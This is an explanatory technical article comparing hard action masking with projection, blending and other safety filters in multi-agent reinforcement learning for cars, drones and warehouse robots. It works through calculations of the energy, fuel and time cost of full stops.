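# Hard action masking and soft safety corrections in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the efficiency cost of full stops

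## How learning vehicles and robots are kept from unsafe actions

In reinforcement learning, a safeguard checks the action a trained program is about to take and can change it before a vehicle or robot carries it out. Engineers fit safeguards to automated cars, warehouse robots and drones that learn by trial and error, because this training alone does not rule out a crash. Some safeguards remove dangerous actions from the program's options, and when few safe actions exist, the only one left may be to brake as hard as possible. Others change the chosen action just enough to make it safe. Researchers also call safeguards "shields" or "safety filters", often without distinguishing between the two approaches.

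### Learning with one agent and with many

At each time step, the learner, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a car, the state is its own position and speed and those of the cars nearby. The agent takes an action, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and then receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, which is now usually a neural network. Training repeats these steps many times and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, point out that this procedure, unlike classical control engineering, doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will respect a limit.

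The problem is harder when several agents learn on the same road, as Bista (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so whenever one agent's policy changes, the environment behaves differently for the rest. A reward for the whole team doesn't identify which agent earned it. Agents can also make choices that are sensible individually but fail in combination. In Bista's example, two drones fly to the same crowded area and leave another without coverage. The number of possible combinations also grows very fast. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions, which makes it impractical to train the team as a single agent.

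Safety has the same joint character. Two drones can each be flying safely, taken singly, and still be on course to hit each other.

Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, divides the field into methods that centralise everything, methods that centralise nothing, and the most common kind, which train agents centrally but have them act separately. Training normally takes place in a simulator, where information about every agent is available. Afterwards, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, each agent has to act on its own history of observations. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, train simulated cars this way. During training, a second network, the critic, uses information from all the cars to estimate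 how well they are doing. On deployment, the critic is removed and every car runs its own copy of the same policy.

The safeguards in different cars all act at the same time, so each one has to evaluate its own car's action without information about what the others will decide.

### Why a penalty for collisions gives no guarantee

The obvious way to teach a policy not to crash is to subtract a large number from its reward whenever it does, which reduces crashes but does not rule them out. In Bista's example, a policy that receives a reward of minus 100 for a collision may still collide if the expected reward elsewhere is larger, if the penalty is on the wrong scale, or if the policy's estimates are poor in situations it has rarely met.

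Penalties for unsafe actions are hard to set correctly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) compares two trips under nine published reward functions. In one trip the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions give the crash the higher score. One of the nine comes from a racing game, so judging it by real-world standards is arguably unfair. All nine are more than five years old, so the count is better evidence of how easy the mistake is to make than of current practice.

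The same paper discusses the objection that a very large penalty can leave the learner stuck. Early in training it drives badly, so every attempt ends in a heavy loss and the best policy it can find is to stay put. The paper suggests starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the driving improves. Still, the reward alone can evidently cause a standstill, even before anyone adds a safeguard.

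A well-designed reward can greatly reduce collisions, but it does not eliminate them, especially on unfamiliar roads. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that trained policies struggle in states unlike those they trained on. Xu and colleagues measured this by training thirty policies, ten for each of three reward designs that all penalised collisions, and then letting them drive with no safeguard. On the road layout used in training, the policies averaged 0.86, 0.71 and 0.05 collisions per kilometre, depending on the design. On a new layout, the figures were 1.27, 1.61 and 0.59.

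Kushwaha and Biron's survey also found that, where test problems overlap, methods that put safety into the reward typically report violation rates of 1 to 10 percent, while methods that filter the action report zero or nearly zero. They offer these figures only as guidance because the studies differ in their tasks and in what they count.

### Five responses at one merge point

For example, a car on the main road and a car on the ramp might be due to reach a merge point at about the same time. The ramp car's policy outputs a gentle acceleration of 1 metre per second squared (m/s²), which is called the nominal action. The safety check calculates that the ramp car must instead slow down by at least 1 m/s² to stay clear of the other car. Its brakes can manage 6 m/s², the limit Xu and colleagues set for their cars. The other figures are invented for illustration.

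**Action masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Suppose the available actions are full braking, medium braking at 3 m/s², holding speed and accelerating. If the last two are unsafe, the mask removes them and the policy chooses between full and medium braking. If the designer had not included medium braking, only full braking would remain. A mask may also have a fallback manoeuvre for when no available action passes the safety check. The fallback is usually maximum braking, but *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mask over lane changes that hands over to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance to the car ahead.

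**Action replacement** lets the policy choose freely, then replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one. Krasowski and colleagues found that published methods either draw the replacement at random from the safe actions or take it from a fail-safe controller. They consider only the fail-safe controller workable when there is no time to compute the whole set of safe actions. For the ramp car, that controller would probably brake at 6 m/s², although 1 m/s² would have been enough.

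**Action projection** also acts after the policy has chosen, but it changes an unsafe action to the nearest one that passes the check. The ramp car slows by exactly 1 m/s². Many such safeguards use a control barrier function, which combines a measure of the safety margin with a limit on how fast that margin may shrink. Finding the nearest action requires a way to measure the distance between actions. This is easy for a car's accelerations, which lie on a scale, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that there may be no sensible distance to minimise for a robot that can only turn left, turn right or wait.

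**Blending** averages the nominal action and a safe action, giving the safe one more weight as risk grows. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, build this into the policy so that correction begins before danger is imminent. With 30 percent of the weight on full braking, the ramp car decelerates at 1.1 m/s² and stays clear. With 20 percent, it decelerates at only 0.4 m/s², which is too little. The blend's safety therefore depends on the rule that sets the weight. *Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) computes the smallest weight on the safe action that meets a safety condition with high probability. This weight falls to zero when the nominal action is already safe.

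Finally, a **reward penalty** does not stop the car from accelerating as proposed at the merge point. In training, the bad score that follows may lead the policy to act differently next time, but on the road the car does not get another attempt.

The terms masking, replacement and projection follow the classification of Krasowski and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues also use. Usage elsewhere is less consistent. For example, *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) calls a filter "smooth blending" when it picks a control close to the nominal one subject to a barrier-type limit, which is projection in the classification used here.

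The main-road car may well run the same safeguard, and if each car assumes that the other will keep coming, both brake. If both stop and neither moves off, they are in deadlock, a state in which agents block one another and none makes progress. Small corrections do not necessarily prevent this. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock among the open problems of filters that project onto a barrier condition, so it would be wrong to compare masking and projection as if only masking led to standstills.

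### Two meanings of "hard" and "soft"

Researchers often classify safeguards as hard or soft, which conflates two independent properties. The first is how strict the safety condition is, meaning whether the system may ever carry out an action that breaks it. The second is how much the safeguard changes the action.

Kushwaha and Biron use "hard" and "soft" to describe strictness. They call a projection filter hard, as long as it can find an action that meets its condition, and a reward penalty soft. Cao and colleagues use "hard intervention" to mean an abrupt one, and they group projection with replacement because both switch on only when the condition fails. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft shield, which makes risky actions less likely, from a hard one, which blocks them. The two shields scored about the same on reward and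 safety in most of its test environments, and the paper concludes that a hard shield is not automatically safer when it relies on a learned estimate of danger, which can be wrong.

Keeping strictness and size apart gives a clearer picture of the ramp car:

| Mechanism | Ramp car's acceleration (m/s²) | Is the safety condition strict? | How far the action moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | −3, or −6 with a coarse menu | Yes | Depends on what the menu still holds |
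| Replacement | −6 | Yes | Far, if the prepared action is full braking |
| Projection | −1 | Yes | As little as the condition allows |
| Blending | −1.1 at 30 percent weight | Only if the weighting rule makes it so | Further as risk grows |
| Reward penalty | +1 | No condition at run time | Not at all |

The term "soft correction" covers projection and blending, the mechanisms that keep most of the nominal action. These corrections can still enforce very strict safety conditions. For example, the filter of Xu and colleagues requires that, after the present action, every car can still brake to a standstill without hitting anything. The cars do not actually have to stop, and the filter applies the control closest to the nominal one that it can find while preserving their ability to do so.

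"Strict" in the table needs a qualification, because a condition can hold at every step only if some available action always meets it. A filter that looks only one step ahead may approve an action that then leaves no acceptable action to follow it. Recursive feasibility is the guarantee that this cannot happen. Safeguards without it need an emergency plan, usually maximum braking, so a projection filter can also end up braking at full force.

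An over-cautious safety check can also cause needless braking, largely regardless of the type of safeguard. Krasowski and colleagues require a check that never passes an unsafe action, which means it will sometimes reject a safe one. The more cautious the check, the fewer actions a mask leaves available, the more often actions are replaced, and the further projected actions move from the original. If a masked car stops where a projected car keeps rolling, the cause may be the mask or a difference between the two systems' checks.

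### During training, afterwards, or both

The simplest approach is to train the policy without a safeguard and add one for deployment. According to Bista, the policy may then never learn to behave safely by itself, so the safeguard has to keep overriding its actions. Running the safeguard during training as well avoids crashes while the policy is learning, which Krasowski and colleagues consider essential whenever training happens on real machines.

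Replacing unsafe actions makes it harder for the policy to learn from them. If a rule replaces ten different reckless proposals with the same full braking, all ten lead to the same outcome, and the learner gets little information about which was least bad. Cao and colleagues make this argument against abrupt interventions in general. They propose blending the policy's action with the safeguard's, so that the outcome still varies a little with the proposal. A common alternative is to penalize the policy slightly each time the safeguard intervenes. Xu and colleagues make the penalty proportional to how much the filter changed the car's next speed and steering angle. Kushwaha and Biron recommend combining the approaches by shaping the reward during training and keeping a strict filter on at execution.

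Whether a safeguard is added during or after training affects any comparison of stops. A policy trained without a safeguard will trigger it often, whatever the safeguard's type, but one trained with it may have learned to avoid doing so. A fair test changes only the safeguard and keeps the policy and its training fixed.

### What to measure

Researchers usually report safety as collisions per kilometre or per run. These figures depend on how collisions are counted. Xu and colleagues, for example, count a crash between two cars twice, once for each car.

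Throughput is the number of vehicles or robots that reach their goals per unit of time. It describes the whole system, whereas travel time describes a single trip. A car that forces its way in shortens its own trip but may lengthen several others, so a shorter trip for one car does not always mean higher throughput. Crashes also lower throughput when a crashed vehicle has to start again on a new route, as in Xu and colleagues' simulator. A safeguard can therefore raise throughput even if it makes individual cars more hesitant.

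Energy use, meaning fuel or electricity per trip or per kilometre, is the measure closest to the concern about needless stops. Xu and colleagues report travel time, stops and jerk, but not energy use. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so it measures abruptness. Designers of driving rewards tend to treat it as a matter of passenger comfort; for example, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for jerk and for braking under comfort. High jerk does not establish high energy use. A car can speed up and slow down abruptly around a steady average speed, or brake smoothly to a halt and lose all its kinetic energy.

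Two numbers measure how often the safeguard intervenes. The intervention rate is the share of actions that the safeguard changes, including changes too small for a passenger to notice. The fallback rate counts only how often the safeguard uses its emergency manoeuvre. Xu and colleagues report it per thousand agent-steps, where one agent-step is one vehicle for one time step.

Neither number measures how often cars stopped completely. Each time step in the simulation lasts a tenth of a second, and braking at 6 m/s² for one step slows a car by about 2 km/h. Stopping a car from 50 km/h takes 24 such steps in a row and about 16 metres. A safeguard could therefore call for maximum braking dozens of times in an hour without stopping the car if those steps were spread out, but the same number in a row could stop it completely.

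Action masking wastes energy and time only if it causes full stops that a smaller correction, meeting the same safety condition, would have avoided. Those stops must also use enough energy, or delay the vehicle and the traffic behind it enough, to matter. The loss from a single stop is easier to estimate than whether the stop was avoidable, because most of that loss follows from the vehicle's mass and speed.

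## What a full stop costs in energy and time, by calculation

A moving car carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this is about 145 kilojoules (kJ), or 40 watt-hours. A full stop removes all of it, and the engine or motor must supply the same amount again to bring the car back to 50 km/h. *Electric Vehicles and their Effect on Network Load* (2019) gives the kinetic energy of a car of similar weight at 80 km/h as 377 kJ, enough to keep it cruising for 50 seconds. Regaining that speed after a stop therefore reduces its range by about 1.1 km.

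### Energy depends on the speeds, not on how hard the car brakes

A car of mass m that slows from speed v to a lower speed u loses ½m(v² − u²) of kinetic energy. Because the speeds are squared, the car loses most of this energy early in the slowdown. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h removes 36 percent of its kinetic energy, slowing to 25 km/h removes 75 percent, and slowing to 10 km/h removes 96 percent. A correction that avoids a full stop therefore saves little kinetic energy unless it keeps the car near its original speed.

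The formula does not include the rate of braking, so a car that brakes from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² loses as much kinetic energy as one that brakes at 0.5 m/s². But gentle braking puts more of that energy to use, because the car travels farther while it slows. If rolling resistance equals 1 percent of the car's weight, it absorbs about 2 kJ over the 16 metres of the hard stop and 28 kJ over the 193 metres of the gentle one. The engine would otherwise have had to supply that energy over the same distance.

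Ding (2000), in *Quantifying the Impact of Traffic-Related and Driver-Related Factors on Vehicle Fuel Consumption*, tested the effect of braking rate with a fuel model for conventional cars. Fuel use hardly changed as the rate rose from 0.25 to 1.5 m/s². These rates are far below those of emergency braking, but a petrol car cannot recover braking energy at any rate, so there is little reason to expect a different result at 6 m/s².

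Kinetic energy also does not depend on the type of engine. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore uses it to score merging vehicles, adding up the kinetic energy each one gains whenever it accelerates and dividing by the distance travelled.

### The time lost

Braking from speed v at a rate b takes v/b seconds, during which the car averages half its original speed. Cruising would have covered the same distance in half the time, so braking costs v/(2b) seconds. Accelerating back at a rate a costs v/(2a) by the same reasoning. The total delay is

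v/(2b) + v/(2a) + standing time.

A car that stops from 50 km/h loses 1.2 seconds braking at 6 m/s² and 2.3 seconds accelerating back to speed at 3 m/s², or about 3.5 seconds in total before any waiting. Few drivers accelerate that briskly, and at 2.2 m/s² the total rises to 4.3 seconds. Harsh braking shortens the delay because the car spends less time at low speed. Braking at 2 m/s² would alone add 3.5 seconds.

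If the car slows only to speed u and then immediately accelerates again, it loses (1 − u/v)² of the time it would lose in a full stop. The table applies both formulas to the 1,500 kg car, with the original rates of 6 and 3 m/s².

| Lowest speed reached from 50 km/h | Kinetic energy shed | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 52 kJ (36%) | 0.1 s |
| 25 km/h | 109 kJ (75%) | 0.9 s |
| 10 km/h | 139 kJ (96%) | 2.2 s |
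| 0 km/h, no waiting | 145 kJ (100%) | 3.5 s |

Slowing to half speed instead of stopping avoids three quarters of the time loss but only a quarter of the energy loss. A safeguard that replaces stops with moderate slowing could therefore shorten travel times considerably but barely change energy use.

Frequent small corrections can use more energy than a full stop. One time step of maximum braking from 50 km/h loses 12 kJ, and 24 such steps in a row would stop the car. If the steps are spread out and the car returns to 50 km/h after each one, it loses about 290 kJ in total, twice as much as in a full stop, for a delay of less than 0.2 seconds. The total is higher because each correction slows the car from its highest speed, where losing 1 km/h takes away the most energy. A projection filter that repeatedly brakes the car slightly could waste energy in this way without ever stopping it.

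### Fuel per stop in a petrol car

Calculating fuel use from kinetic energy requires a model of the engine. Elbassuoni, Asfoor and Abdel-Rahim (2015), in *Calibration of Multi-Scale Energy and Emission Models*, simulated an 1,800 kg car with a two-litre petrol engine and an automatic gearbox. They compared the fuel it burned over 720 feet (219 metres) when accelerating normally from rest and when cruising, then repeated the comparison for a car that had slowed only to 10 mph (16 km/h).

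| Cruising speed | Extra fuel after a full stop | Extra fuel after slowing to 16 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 4.8 g | 1.7 g |
| 56 km/h | 12.3 g | 9.9 g |
| 72 km/h | 18.3 g | 15.6 g |
| 89 km/h | 26.3 g | 23.8 g |

At the three higher speeds, keeping the car rolling at 16 km/h saves only 10 to 19 percent of the fuel. The larger saving at 40 km/h is less reliable because the simulated car cruised in a low gear at that speed and burned almost twice as much fuel per metre as at 56 km/h. Subtracting this cruising fuel makes the stop appear to use little extra fuel.

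These estimates are probably low. They leave out fuel burned while braking and idling, and they imply a very efficient engine. At 72 km/h the car has 364 kJ of kinetic energy, while 18.3 grams of petrol contain about 780 kJ, so nearly half of the extra fuel's energy would have to become kinetic energy. Still, Ding's older model gives a similar order of magnitude. In that model, one typical stop in a 4.5 km trip raised fuel use by less than 10 percent, or no more than about 40 millilitres at 80 km/h. The stops from 72 and 89 km/h in the table use 24 and 35 millilitres.

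Alshayeb, Stevanovic and Park (2021), in *Field-Based Prediction Models for Stop Penalty in Traffic Signal Timing Optimization*, used recorded driving instead. Their data covered 177 vehicle models and 1,850 hours on Michigan roads, and they estimated fuel use from the air drawn into each engine. They expressed the extra fuel a stop uses as the number of seconds of idling that would burn the same amount. This figure ranged only from 67 to 105 seconds as the speed before the stop varied, but from 15 to 350 seconds as the speed after it varied. A car that stops on a fast road and then turns onto a slow one therefore uses relatively little extra fuel. This makes sense because a petrol car burns little fuel while slowing down and a lot while speeding up again.

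A stop uses more fuel in heavier vehicles. Alshayeb and colleagues expressed the fuel used in a stop as the seconds of idling that would burn the same amount, and found that this figure was roughly 1.2 to 3 times as high for light trucks as for cars. Their figures include all the fuel burned while slowing and accelerating, without subtracting what the vehicle would have burned by cruising instead, so they should come out higher than those of Elbassuoni and colleagues, who equate a stop from 40 km/h with 46 seconds of idling. Both sets of figures are well above the 10 seconds or so typically used in programs for timing traffic signals.

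Idling uses little fuel by comparison. At the rate implied by those 46 seconds, a car would have to idle for almost three minutes to burn as much fuel as it needs to regain 72 km/h. Waiting accounts for most of the fuel used only when a car is stuck, as in a deadlock.

Avoiding stops can save fuel on real roads. *Reducing Road Vehicle Fuel Consumption by Exploiting Connectivity and Automation* (2020), a literature survey, cites work in which a passenger car used 14 percent less fuel by driving more smoothly at traffic lights, both in simulation and in an experiment. But fewer stops do not always mean lower fuel consumption. In *Impact of Intersection Control on Battery Electric Vehicle Energy Consumption*, Ahn, Park and Rakha (2020) simulated a junction in Virginia where main-road traffic arrives at 88 km/h and only the side road has stop signs. Replacing the signs with a roundabout cut the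 average delay from 18.8 to 6.1 seconds per vehicle but raised petrol consumption by 126 percent, probably because main-road traffic now had to slow to about 50 km/h, which sheds 68 percent of its kinetic energy without a full stop.

For electric cars in the same simulation, the roundabout reduced energy use by 2.3 percent.

### What an electric car gets back

An electric car can recover some energy while slowing down by running its motor as a generator to charge the battery. The share recovered by this regenerative braking varies widely. Kropiwnicki and Gawlas (2023), in *Estimation of the Regenerative Braking Process Efficiency in Electric Vehicles*, drove three electric cars over a 21.7 km route in Gdańsk and compared the energy flowing through the battery with the energy available from braking. A small Smart EQ recovered 21 percent and a Hyundai Ioniq 5 recovered 77 percent, a difference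 they attribute to motor power and battery size. They could turn regeneration off only in the third car, a Mazda MX-30, so they measured its drive efficiency, 87 percent, and assumed the same value for the other two.

Returning to 50 km/h after a stop requires 145 kJ of kinetic energy, which takes 166 kJ from the battery at 87 percent efficiency. If the car recovers 21 percent of its braking energy, it gets back 30 kJ, so the stop uses a net 136 kJ, or 38 watt-hours. If it recovers 77 percent, the net use is 55 kJ, or 15 watt-hours. The Mazda used 181 watt-hours per kilometre with regeneration off, so a stop uses about as much energy as driving 80 to 210 metres.

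Those recovery rates come from ordinary traffic. An emergency stop can produce more power than the motor can absorb. Braking the 1,500 kg car at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h produces 125 kilowatts (kW) at first. A motor limited to 60 kW, the rated power of the Smart, could capture at most 73 percent of the energy, before conversion losses. From 100 km/h it could capture at most 42 percent. Porsche's *How the Taycan Recovers Energy While Driving* gives that car's limit as 290 kW and describes about 90 percent of everyday braking as fully electric, but full braking from top speed in a loaded car produces more than two megawatts.

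The motor's braking force is also limited. The electric kart in *Electric Racing Kart with BLDC Drive, LiFePO4 Battery System, Traction Control* (2026) can slow at up to 4.4 m/s² using only its motor, and less above 44 km/h, so harder braking needs the hydraulic brake. Some cars may also use the friction brakes in an emergency even when the motor could brake harder. *VEHRON* (2026), a simulation framework for electric cars, lists emergency stops and low speeds among the situations in which friction brakes provide some of the braking. It also turns regeneration off when the battery is full.

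How hard a car brakes affects its energy loss more if it is electric than if it runs on petrol. A safeguard that falls back on maximum braking may waste energy that an electric car would have recovered in a slower stop from the same speed, although the loss is still likely to be smaller than a petrol car's.

The gentlest slowdown doesn't always use the least energy, however. *Optimizing regenerative braking* (2021) compares a car that coasts down to a lower speed with one that covers the same distance by braking quickly to that speed and then holding it. The second car spends more of the distance at low speed, where air resistance is weaker. When the speed falls by half, from 60 to 30 mph, quick braking uses less energy if energy conversion is more than 68 percent efficient in each direction. For smaller changes of speed, the required efficiency is higher. In the car modelled in *Energy Modeling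 of Deceleration Strategies for Electric Vehicles* (2023), coasting used the least energy and regenerative braking took the least time.

A car with early notice that it must slow down can often avoid stopping. *Effects of eco-driving on energy consumption and battery degradation for electric vehicles* (2024) simulated an electric car passing two traffic lights under 16 combinations of signal timing. Slowing earlier and more gradually cut the combined cost of electricity and battery wear by about 23 percent on average, with a range of 0 to 47 percent. Some of that saving came from lower cruising speeds, so avoiding the stops alone would save less. The saving also depends on advance notice, which a safeguard does not have when it reacts to another car's sudden movement.

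An electric car uses very little energy while standing still. Ahn and colleagues used a model that assumes a constant 700 watts for auxiliary systems, so a 30-second wait adds 21 kJ.

### Drones and warehouse robots

For a hovering drone, the proportions are reversed. A 1.5 kg drone with four rotors, each 24 cm across, carries 75 joules of kinetic energy when flying at 10 m/s. Staying in the air takes at least 86 watts, even with ideal rotors, so that kinetic energy would power less than one second of hovering. If a safeguard makes the drone stop and wait for ten seconds, the wait uses more than eleven times as much energy as the drone lost by stopping. The effect on the battery depends mainly on how long the safeguard keeps the drone in the air, so a small detour can use more energy than a stop if it takes longer.

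A warehouse robot moves so slowly that its kinetic energy hardly matters. A loaded robot weighing 500 kg and moving at 1.5 m/s carries about 560 joules, less than half a percent of the energy of the car at 50 km/h. If its computer and sensors draw 100 watts, they use that much energy in under six seconds while the robot stands still. Braking to a stop and accelerating again at 1 m/s² delays the robot by 1.5 seconds. Most of the loss from a stop in a warehouse comes from the time that the robot and those behind it spend waiting.

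For cars, the extra fuel used by stops matters only if stops are frequent. The petrol car simulated by Elbassuoni and colleagues burns 64 grams of fuel per kilometre when cruising at 56 km/h, and each stop adds 12.3 grams. One avoidable stop per kilometre would raise its consumption by 19 percent, while one per 100 kilometres would raise it by 0.2 percent, too little for a driver to notice. The increase for a car with action masking depends on how often the mask causes an avoidable stop, which cannot be calculated from mass and speed.

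## Why masking can end in full braking, and what corrections change

How often a safeguard causes an avoidable stop depends on which actions it allows at each decision. A single car approaching a line shows how masking and correction differ. The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 12 metres from the line, and the policy chooses an acceleration every 0.5 seconds. The safety check requires that after each half second the car can still stop before the line by braking at 6 m/s².

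With acceleration a, the car covers 5 + 0.125a metres before the next decision and ends at 10 + 0.5a m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another (10 + 0.5a)²/12 metres. An action therefore passes the check if

5 + 0.125a + (10 + 0.5a)²/12 ≤ 12.

Every acceleration from −6 up to about −1.44 m/s² passes. Holding speed fails, because the car would need 13.3 metres in total.

### What a mask leaves on the menu

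A policy with a fixed menu of actions gives each one a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, the softmax, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. A mask first sets the scores of unsafe actions to minus infinity, or in practice to a very large negative number. If l(a) is the score of action a, and m(a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, the probability of choosing a becomes

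π(a) = m(a)·exp(l(a)) / Σ m(b)·exp(l(b)),

where the sum runs over every action b on the menu. The safe actions keep their proportions to one another. In a small example in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), a mask removes one of three actions and leaves the other two with a probability of one half each.

Suppose the car can choose accelerations of −6, 0 and +3 m/s², and the policy gives them probabilities of 5, 35 and 60 percent. The mask removes the last two, so the probability of full braking rises from 5 to 100 percent. Half a second later, the car has slowed to 7 m/s. The car brakes fully, even though the policy gave a high probability to keeping it moving, because it has no option between full braking and holding speed.

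Adding −2 to the available actions removes most of the problem, because it passes the check and slows the car only to 9 m/s. But full braking (−6) is still allowed, and the mask does not favor gentler safe actions. If the policy originally assigned 5 percent probability to −6 and 20 percent to −2, the mask raises these to 20 and 80 percent. A policy that samples from the new probabilities would still brake fully one time in five, while one that always takes the most probable action would choose −2.

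Full braking therefore results from the coarse menu of actions as much as from the mask, and masks can also work on continuous actions. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes three masks of this kind. The distributional mask sets the probability of every action outside the allowed set to zero and rescales the rest, much as the softmax mask does for a menu. The ray mask maps the whole range of actions into the allowed set by scaling each action along a line from the set's centre.

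For the car, whose accelerations range from −6 to +3, the ray mask would turn +3 into −1.44 and holding speed (0) into −2.46. It would also turn −2, which was already safe, into −3.1. The mask avoids full braking here, but it makes the car brake harder than safety requires.

### Projection onto a barrier condition

A projection filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step. For the car, it finds the acceleration a that minimises

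(a − a_nom)²,

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(present state) and −6 ≤ a ≤ 3.

Here a_nom is the nominal action and h is the safety margin, which must not become negative. The inequality is the control barrier condition, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that the car may use up in one step. A natural margin for the car is its spare stopping room, the distance to the line minus the distance it needs to stop. At the start this is 12 − 8.33 = 3.67 metres.

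With γ = 1, the car may use all of its spare room at once, and the condition is the same as the original check. If the policy proposes holding speed, the filter returns −1.44 m/s² and the car slows to 9.3 m/s. With γ = 0.5, the car must keep half its spare room, so it brakes at 3.6 m/s² in the first step and 4.4 m/s² in the second. The choice of γ therefore determines whether a projection filter brakes late and abruptly or early and gradually.

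If the constraints are linear in the action, this problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Stopping distance depends on the square of speed, so the car's constraint is not quite linear. Xu and colleagues therefore replace each constraint with a linear approximation, solve the quadratic program, and test the result against the exact constraint. If the result fails, their filter adds the violated constraints and tries again, at most three times. If it still fails, the filter applies maximum braking.

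When the filter can change both acceleration and steering, the "nearest" action depends on how it weighs the two. Xu and colleagues penalize a change of 1 m/s² in acceleration as much as a change of about 0.32 radians per second in steering rate. With a smaller penalty on acceleration changes, the same filter would brake more and steer less.

The smallest immediate correction is not always the best plan. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that such filters are short-sighted, because they minimise the change to the present action and ignore its effect on later reward. After the −1.44 step, the car has no spare stopping room. If the way stays blocked, it must brake fully from the next step until it stops. A driver who knew the way would stay blocked could have braked at a steady 4.2 m/s² from the start.

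### Blending a risky action with a safe one

Blending executes

a = (1 − λ)·a_nom + λ·a_safe,

where the weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If both actions are within the limits of the brakes and engine, so is their average, but too small a weight still leaves it unsafe. With full braking as the safe action, the car needs a weight of at least 24 percent if the policy proposes to hold speed, and 49 percent if it proposes +3.

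Two safe actions can have an unsafe average. A car may be able to pass an obstacle by steering left or right, but averaging the two would steer it straight into the obstacle.

In their method, AutoSafe, Cao and colleagues base the weight on the safe action on the smallest weight that would suffice. Ignoring randomness, this minimum equals the nominal action's safety shortfall divided by the total gain from switching to the safe action. Holding speed leaves the car 1.33 metres short of stopping room, while full braking leaves it 3.67 metres to spare, a gain of 5 metres. The minimum weight is then 1.33/5, or 27 percent, and the car brakes at 1.6 m/s².

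This is slightly more than necessary because the calculation assumes the safety margin changes in a straight line between the two actions, while the car's margin follows a curve slightly above that line. If the curve ran below the line, the same calculation could give too little weight.

AutoSafe does not calculate this weight while running, because the uncertainty in the margin is hard to estimate reliably. It uses a curve with a similar shape:

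λ = (exp(p(1 − d)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

The margin d is scaled to equal 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The sharpness p is learned along with the policy. At d = 0.5, a sharpness of 1 gives the safe action 38 percent of the weight, and a sharpness of 5 gives it 8 percent. A high sharpness therefore delays most of the correction until the boundary is close.

Because the curve alone does not guarantee safety, AutoSafe also has a hard trigger, which sets λ to 1 when the margin runs out or the check predicts a violation. If the safe action is full braking, the car then brakes fully, as it would under replacement. The earlier, milder corrections are meant to make this rarer.

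Blending's early corrections can also slow a car when projection would leave its action unchanged. At a weight of 30 percent, the car cannot accelerate at more than 0.3 m/s², even if its policy proposes 3 m/s² and that would be safe.

The table compares the safeguards for a 1,500 kg car whose policy proposes to hold speed. It assumes the policy chooses −2 when the mask allows it.

| Safeguard | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s | Kinetic energy shed |
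|---|---|---|---|
| Mask over −6, 0 and +3 | −6 | 7.0 m/s | 38 kJ |
| Replacement with full braking | −6 | 7.0 m/s | 38 kJ |
| Ray mask | −2.46 | 8.8 m/s | 17 kJ |
| Mask over −6, −2, 0 and +3 | −2 | 9.0 m/s | 14 kJ |
| Blending at 27 percent | −1.6 | 9.2 m/s | 12 kJ |
| Projection, γ = 1 | −1.44 | 9.3 m/s | 10 kJ |

These differences matter only if the way clears. If it stays blocked, every car in the table loses all 75 kJ of its kinetic energy. The projected car stops at the line after 2.0 seconds. The car with the coarse mask has spare room after its first hard braking, so it can hold 7 m/s for one step before braking fully again. It stops after 2.2 seconds, 17 centimetres short of the line.

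The projected car gains half a second at nearly full speed, during which another vehicle might move out of the way. Its advantage in real traffic depends on how many conflicts disappear within that time, which this calculation cannot show.

### When no correction is small enough, or any exists

A cruder safety margin can leave a projection filter with no acceptable action. Suppose the margin is the car's distance to the line, and the barrier condition lets that distance shrink by at most half in each step. Holding speed takes the car from 12 metres away to 7 metres away, which is allowed. In the next step the car may travel at most 3.5 metres, but even under full braking it travels 4.25 metres. No permitted acceleration satisfies the condition, so the program is infeasible.

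By then the car needs 8.3 metres to stop and has only 7, so it cannot avoid crossing the line and will reach it at 4 m/s. The filter allowed the action that led to this state.

Xu and colleagues trace the failure to a condition that checks only the next step. This condition lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction regardless of speed, even though stopping distance grows with the square of speed. It requires no braking while the car is far away, and by the time it does, braking may no longer be enough. In their simulated traffic, every collision under this kind of filter followed a step at which the program had no solution.

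When the program is infeasible, the filter can make an emergency stop, as an earlier safeguard for connected cars does, but Xu and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the stop will prevent a collision. The filter can instead relax the condition and penalise each violation heavily in the optimisation, which produces an action but not necessarily a safe one.

Zhang and colleagues instead train a filter to balance predicted harm against the change to the nominal action. They weight harm heavily, so when no action meets the safety condition, the filter tends towards the least harmful one. When their humanoid robot is pushed hard near a person, it stops trying to keep its balance and falls away from the person. Because the filter's estimate of harm is learned, they do not present the filter as a formal guarantee of safety.

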